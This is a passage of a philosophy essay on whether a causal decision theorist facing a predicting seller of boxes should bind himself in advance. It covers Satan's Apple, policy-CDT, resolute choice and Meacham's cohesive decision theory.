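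The table compares each bond's value to him on Saturday and on Monday. It assumes that on Monday he thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box, and that whenever he buys a box she did not predict, she had predicted the other one.

| What he binds himself to do | Value on Saturday | Value on Monday | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
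| Buy B1 (or buy B2) | −$0.25 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Toss the coin | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Declining is worth the same on both days, but the value of committing to a box changes. On Saturday, committing to B1 would probably cause the seller to predict B1 and leave it empty. On Monday she has already filled the boxes, so the value of the same commitment depends on how likely he now thinks it is that B1 holds money. One of the boxes is always worth at least 50 cents to him. If he can choose freely among the commitments on Monday, CDT therefore allows him to commit to a box but never to declining.

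Binding himself to B1 on Monday only brings Tuesday's purchase forward by a day. The seller has predicted which box he will end up with, and she is right three times in four regardless of how he comes to buy it. Deliberating on Monday doesn't help, because his choice between the bonds is as unstable as Tuesday's choice between the boxes.

Being able to bind himself on Monday can even leave the agent worse off. He would otherwise pay 20 cents to opt out of the offer, but instead he turns the opt-out down, binds himself to buying a box and loses 25 cents on average. He would bind himself on Monday to declining the boxes only if he could neither bind himself to buying one nor decide by a coin toss.

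Binding oneself after the prediction can still cure indecision. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus, in which the traveller starts halfway between the two cities. He can reach either in an hour, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours from now. Each time he makes progress towards one city, he grows more confident that Death is there and turns back, so he wastes four hours in the heat. If he could bind himself to one city, he would spend those hours in a tavern. The bond would not improve his chance of surviving the next day, because Death has already chosen where to wait.

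### Is it the buyer's fault that he can't bind himself?

Oesterheld and Conitzer cite R. Eric Barnes (1997) and Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) on the value of committing before the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who expects to take both boxes should pay up to $999,000 beforehand to be bound to take only one.

Some causal theorists blame the agent's inability to bind herself, not the theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue for this with the case of Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within an hour. She may keep any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking any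 given piece than refusing it. If she follows CDT and is sure that taking one piece won't influence her later choices, she takes every piece and is expelled.

If Eve plans to stop after a million pieces but remains free to revise the plan, she will have as much reason to take the next piece as she had to take the others. Only an irrevocable commitment helps, and Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper, notes that agents in such cases are open to a money pump, a series of trades that drains their money, although their preferences have no obvious defect.

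This defence rests on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects it by comparing it with a similar defence involving mixed acts, on which a bad result doesn't count if it arises only for agents who can't randomise. Both defences answer a complaint about one decision problem with a solution to another, which Armendt warned against. If a buyer loses his dollar, the fact that a bond would have saved it doesn't show whether he chose well.

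Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that we shouldn't blame any particular decision theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But the buyer can't use this excuse, since a follower of EDT keeps her dollar without binding herself.

Even if we accepted the Binding Principle, it would not excuse every loss. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. The agent can never influence it, so a causal theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes. Similarly, if the seller had made her prediction from a study of the buyer's parents, the prediction would already have been made on every day of his life, as it has been on Monday. However early he bound himself, he would still bind himself to buying a box.

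### How strong must the bond be?

Suppose that on Saturday the buyer leaves a deposit with a friend, who will keep it if the buyer buys a box. On Tuesday he will be most tempted to buy if he is sure that he will decline. In that case, if the seller's errors about refusers are evenly split, each box is worth $1.625 to him before he counts the deposit. A deposit of $1.63 is therefore enough to make declining his best act, whatever he believes about his own choice.

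A smaller deposit can do more harm than having none. With $1 at stake and credence d that he will decline, a deliberator who divides the rest of his credence equally between the boxes values each at

0.5 + 1.125d − 1 dollars.

This is zero when d is 4/9, so he ends up about 44% confident that he will decline. If he buys, he loses $1.25 on average, including the deposit. If he buys as often as he expects to, he loses about 69 cents per offer, compared with 25 cents without a deposit.

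If the agent can get out of a contract by paying a dollar, the contract binds him no more than a one-dollar deposit would.

The buyer's bond doesn't have to be perfect, because he faces only one offer. If it failed once in a hundred times and he then bought a box as usual, that risk would cost him a quarter of a cent on average. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that Eve's bond, by contrast, would fail if she had even a one in ten million chance of slipping at each piece, independently of the others, because over infinitely many offers she would almost certainly slip infinitely often.

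### Keeping to a plan without a mechanism

Some philosophers think a rational agent can keep to a plan without locks or deposits. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), an agent adopts a plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh. David Gauthier argued in 1989 that in problems like Newcomb's, an agent should evaluate whole plans rather than single decisions. A buyer who followed either view could resolve on Saturday to decline and then decline on Tuesday.

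Meacham separates these two ideas of binding. An agent may have an extra act available, such as signing the contract, which leads directly to the outcome of following a plan. Or she may have the willpower to do whatever she has planned. He argues that willpower does not help an agent who always follows standard decision theory. If her plan agrees with the theory at every step, she does what she would have done anyway. If it departs from the theory at some step, she stops following the theory by carrying it out.

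The buyer departs from CDT if he keeps his Saturday resolution on Tuesday. Worse, the more he trusts the resolution, the more valuable the boxes look to him. McClennen and Gauthier would have him decline both boxes even though he values each at more than $1.60. They may be right, but then they are proposing an alternative to CDT, whereas someone who signs a contract on Saturday follows CDT in signing it.

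### Policy-CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider building the commitment into the theory. Under what they call policy-CDT, the buyer does on Tuesday whatever he would have bound himself to do on Monday, although he had no way of binding himself. He has four policies to compare, and on Monday their causal expected utilities are:

| Policy | Value on Monday | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
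| Refuse to pay, then buy B1 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse to pay, then buy B2 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse to pay, then decline | $0 | $0 |

Declining both the opt-out and the boxes beats paying to opt out, whatever the boxes contain. Under policy-CDT the buyer therefore never opts out, and he avoids that certain loss. But if he really takes Monday's point of view, the policy of refusing to pay and then buying a box ranks higher still, so he follows it. A thousand such buyers would lose about $250 in total, while a thousand ordinary causal buyers would pay $200 to opt out. Policy-CDT makes his advice to himself consistent from Monday to Tuesday, but he loses about five cents more on average than an ordinary causal buyer.

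Without an opt-out, the buyer has only one decision to make, so policy-CDT agrees with CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the buyer still loses money on average.

### Where does a decision problem begin?

The buyer would do better if he judged his options as he would have on Saturday. Policy-CDT might allow this if he had a decision to make on Saturday, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show how trivial that decision could be. In their example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem the next day. On Thursday she has no idea that this is likely to happen.

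Suppose policy-CDT tells her to follow the policy she would have committed to just before the first decision in the problem. If the problem includes the peppermint, that decision comes before the scan, so she takes one box; otherwise it comes after the scan, and she takes both. Likewise, the buyer would decline the boxes on Tuesday if someone had offered him a peppermint on the Saturday before the prediction, and would otherwise buy one.

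This violates what McClennen calls separability, the principle that what an agent should do now does not depend on which decisions she faced earlier. A causal theorist will find the violation hard to accept here, because the peppermint has no bearing on the money.

She could remove the arbitrariness by fixing the starting point once and for all. But every adult has made some trivial choice before any prediction made about her today. If those choices count as starting points, policy-CDT starts at the beginning of her life and recommends one box in nearly every version of Newcomb's problem. If they don't count, and each problem begins with the present choice, policy-CDT is the same as CDT.

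Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory takes the early starting point. A strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Its value is

C(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) × u₀(w),

where w runs over the ways the world might be, u₀ is the agent's initial utility function, and P₀(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S. The supposition may be causal or evidential. She then performs whichever act the best strategy prescribes for her present situation.

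In the causal version, the buyer would decline even a single surprise offer, without a contract, a resolution or any foresight, provided that his strategy influenced the seller's prediction. He would also take one box whenever the prediction was made during his lifetime, which gives up the verdict that led most causal theorists to their view. Meacham admits that the theory can give bad advice to people who won't follow it later. For example, it recommends that an alcoholic join her friends at the bar and not drink, even if she is nearly certain that she would drink.

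Oesterheld and Conitzer's other case concerns whose decisions count as part of the problem. The buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents, and he decides on Tuesday whether to buy a box. They share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If both follow standard CDT, she foresees his purchase and pays.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear how policy-CDT should apply to this couple. If each spouse considers only their own decisions, the husband has a single choice and would buy a box, so his wife is right to pay. The couple then lose 20 cents for certain, although one person making both decisions would have refused to pay. To prevent this, policy-CDT would have to treat the spouses as one decision maker because they want the same thing.

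Arntzenius and colleagues accept the opposite comparison. They replace Eve with an infinite sequence of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece of apple. All of the advisors want what is best for her, but the advisor for piece 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking his piece. Arntzenius and colleagues think a person who can't bind herself is in the same position as the advisors. A causal theorist who agrees has no reason to adopt policy-CDT for one person or for the couple. One who disagrees may have to accept a further theory that Meacham sketches, which ranks assignments of strategies to every possible agent and has each person follow the strategy that the top-ranked assignment gives them.

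### Offers that come without warning

A buyer who first hears of the boxes on Tuesday is too late to bind himself. Oesterheld and Conitzer also doubt that people can commit themselves to any course of action they like, even with notice. Perhaps he should have taken out a general bond years ago, covering any seller of this kind.

Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that we can't assume this kind of binding helps, though Wolfgang Spohn has defended it for Newcomb's problem. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again chooses between taking only an opaque box and also taking a transparent box containing $1,000. This time a demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box if the agent is disposed to take both boxes in the original problem, and nothing otherwise. Everyone should now take both boxes. If they do, those who had bound themselves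 to take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who hadn't get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to prefer either disposition when we don't know which demon is more common.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often reward those they judge to be trustworthy, while demons who punish them for it are rare. Schwarz answered that ordinary people also care about integrity, reputation and other people's welfare, so everyday cooperation may not be a Newcomb problem.

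The buyer has better evidence about what he is likely to face, because sellers profit from finding people like him, while anyone who gave such people prizes would lose money. This makes a general bond against predicting sellers more attractive than one for Newcomb's problem, but it still has to be cheap. A $10 bond is worth buying only if he expects more than 40 offers from sellers who are right three times in four.

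CDT would also have him write a bond that protects him only from sellers who have not yet made their predictions, because those are the only predictions he can influence. If he signs it today, it should commit him to declining boxes from any seller who makes her prediction after today. For a seller who has already made hers, CDT would have him add a clause that commits him to buying a box.

The seller could also offer on Saturday to leave him off Tuesday's list for 20 cents, and he would accept, as he would on Monday.

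### What does a causal theorist concede by recommending a bond?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers causal theorists a way to recommend both the bond and the purchase. A rational person may prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. Someone who failed to prepare and takes both boxes made a mistake earlier, but her act is rational given her circumstances. By the same reasoning, the buyer should have become someone who declines the offer, but since he hasn't, he should buy.

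This is coherent. Someone surrounded by blackmailers might benefit from becoming a person who ignores threats, but it wouldn't follow that she should ignore a threat when doing so will certainly destroy the world. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* also questions the assumption that we should act on the dispositions we would want to have.

Causal theorists disagree about whether the prepared agent still makes a choice when the time comes. The encyclopedia describes her as choosing freely. Schwarz thinks that a truly bound agent no longer decides anything and carries out her plan like an automaton, so she never rationally decides to take one box. On his account, binding the buyer gives CDT no way to endorse declining on Tuesday, because she then makes no choice on Tuesday that could be evaluated.

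People usually bind themselves because they expect to change. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because the Sirens would distort what he wanted. Arntzenius and colleagues stress that binding can also help someone who remains rational and whose values stay the same. But Eve needs her bond because standard decision theory gives her a reason to take each further piece, and the causal theorist has to explain the buyer's need for a bond in the same way. The buyer wants the same things on Tuesday as he did on Saturday, and he can decline the boxes without help. If his bond unexpectedly failed on Tuesday morning, CDT would tell him to buy a box, and if it held, he would pay up to $1.62 to be released from it.
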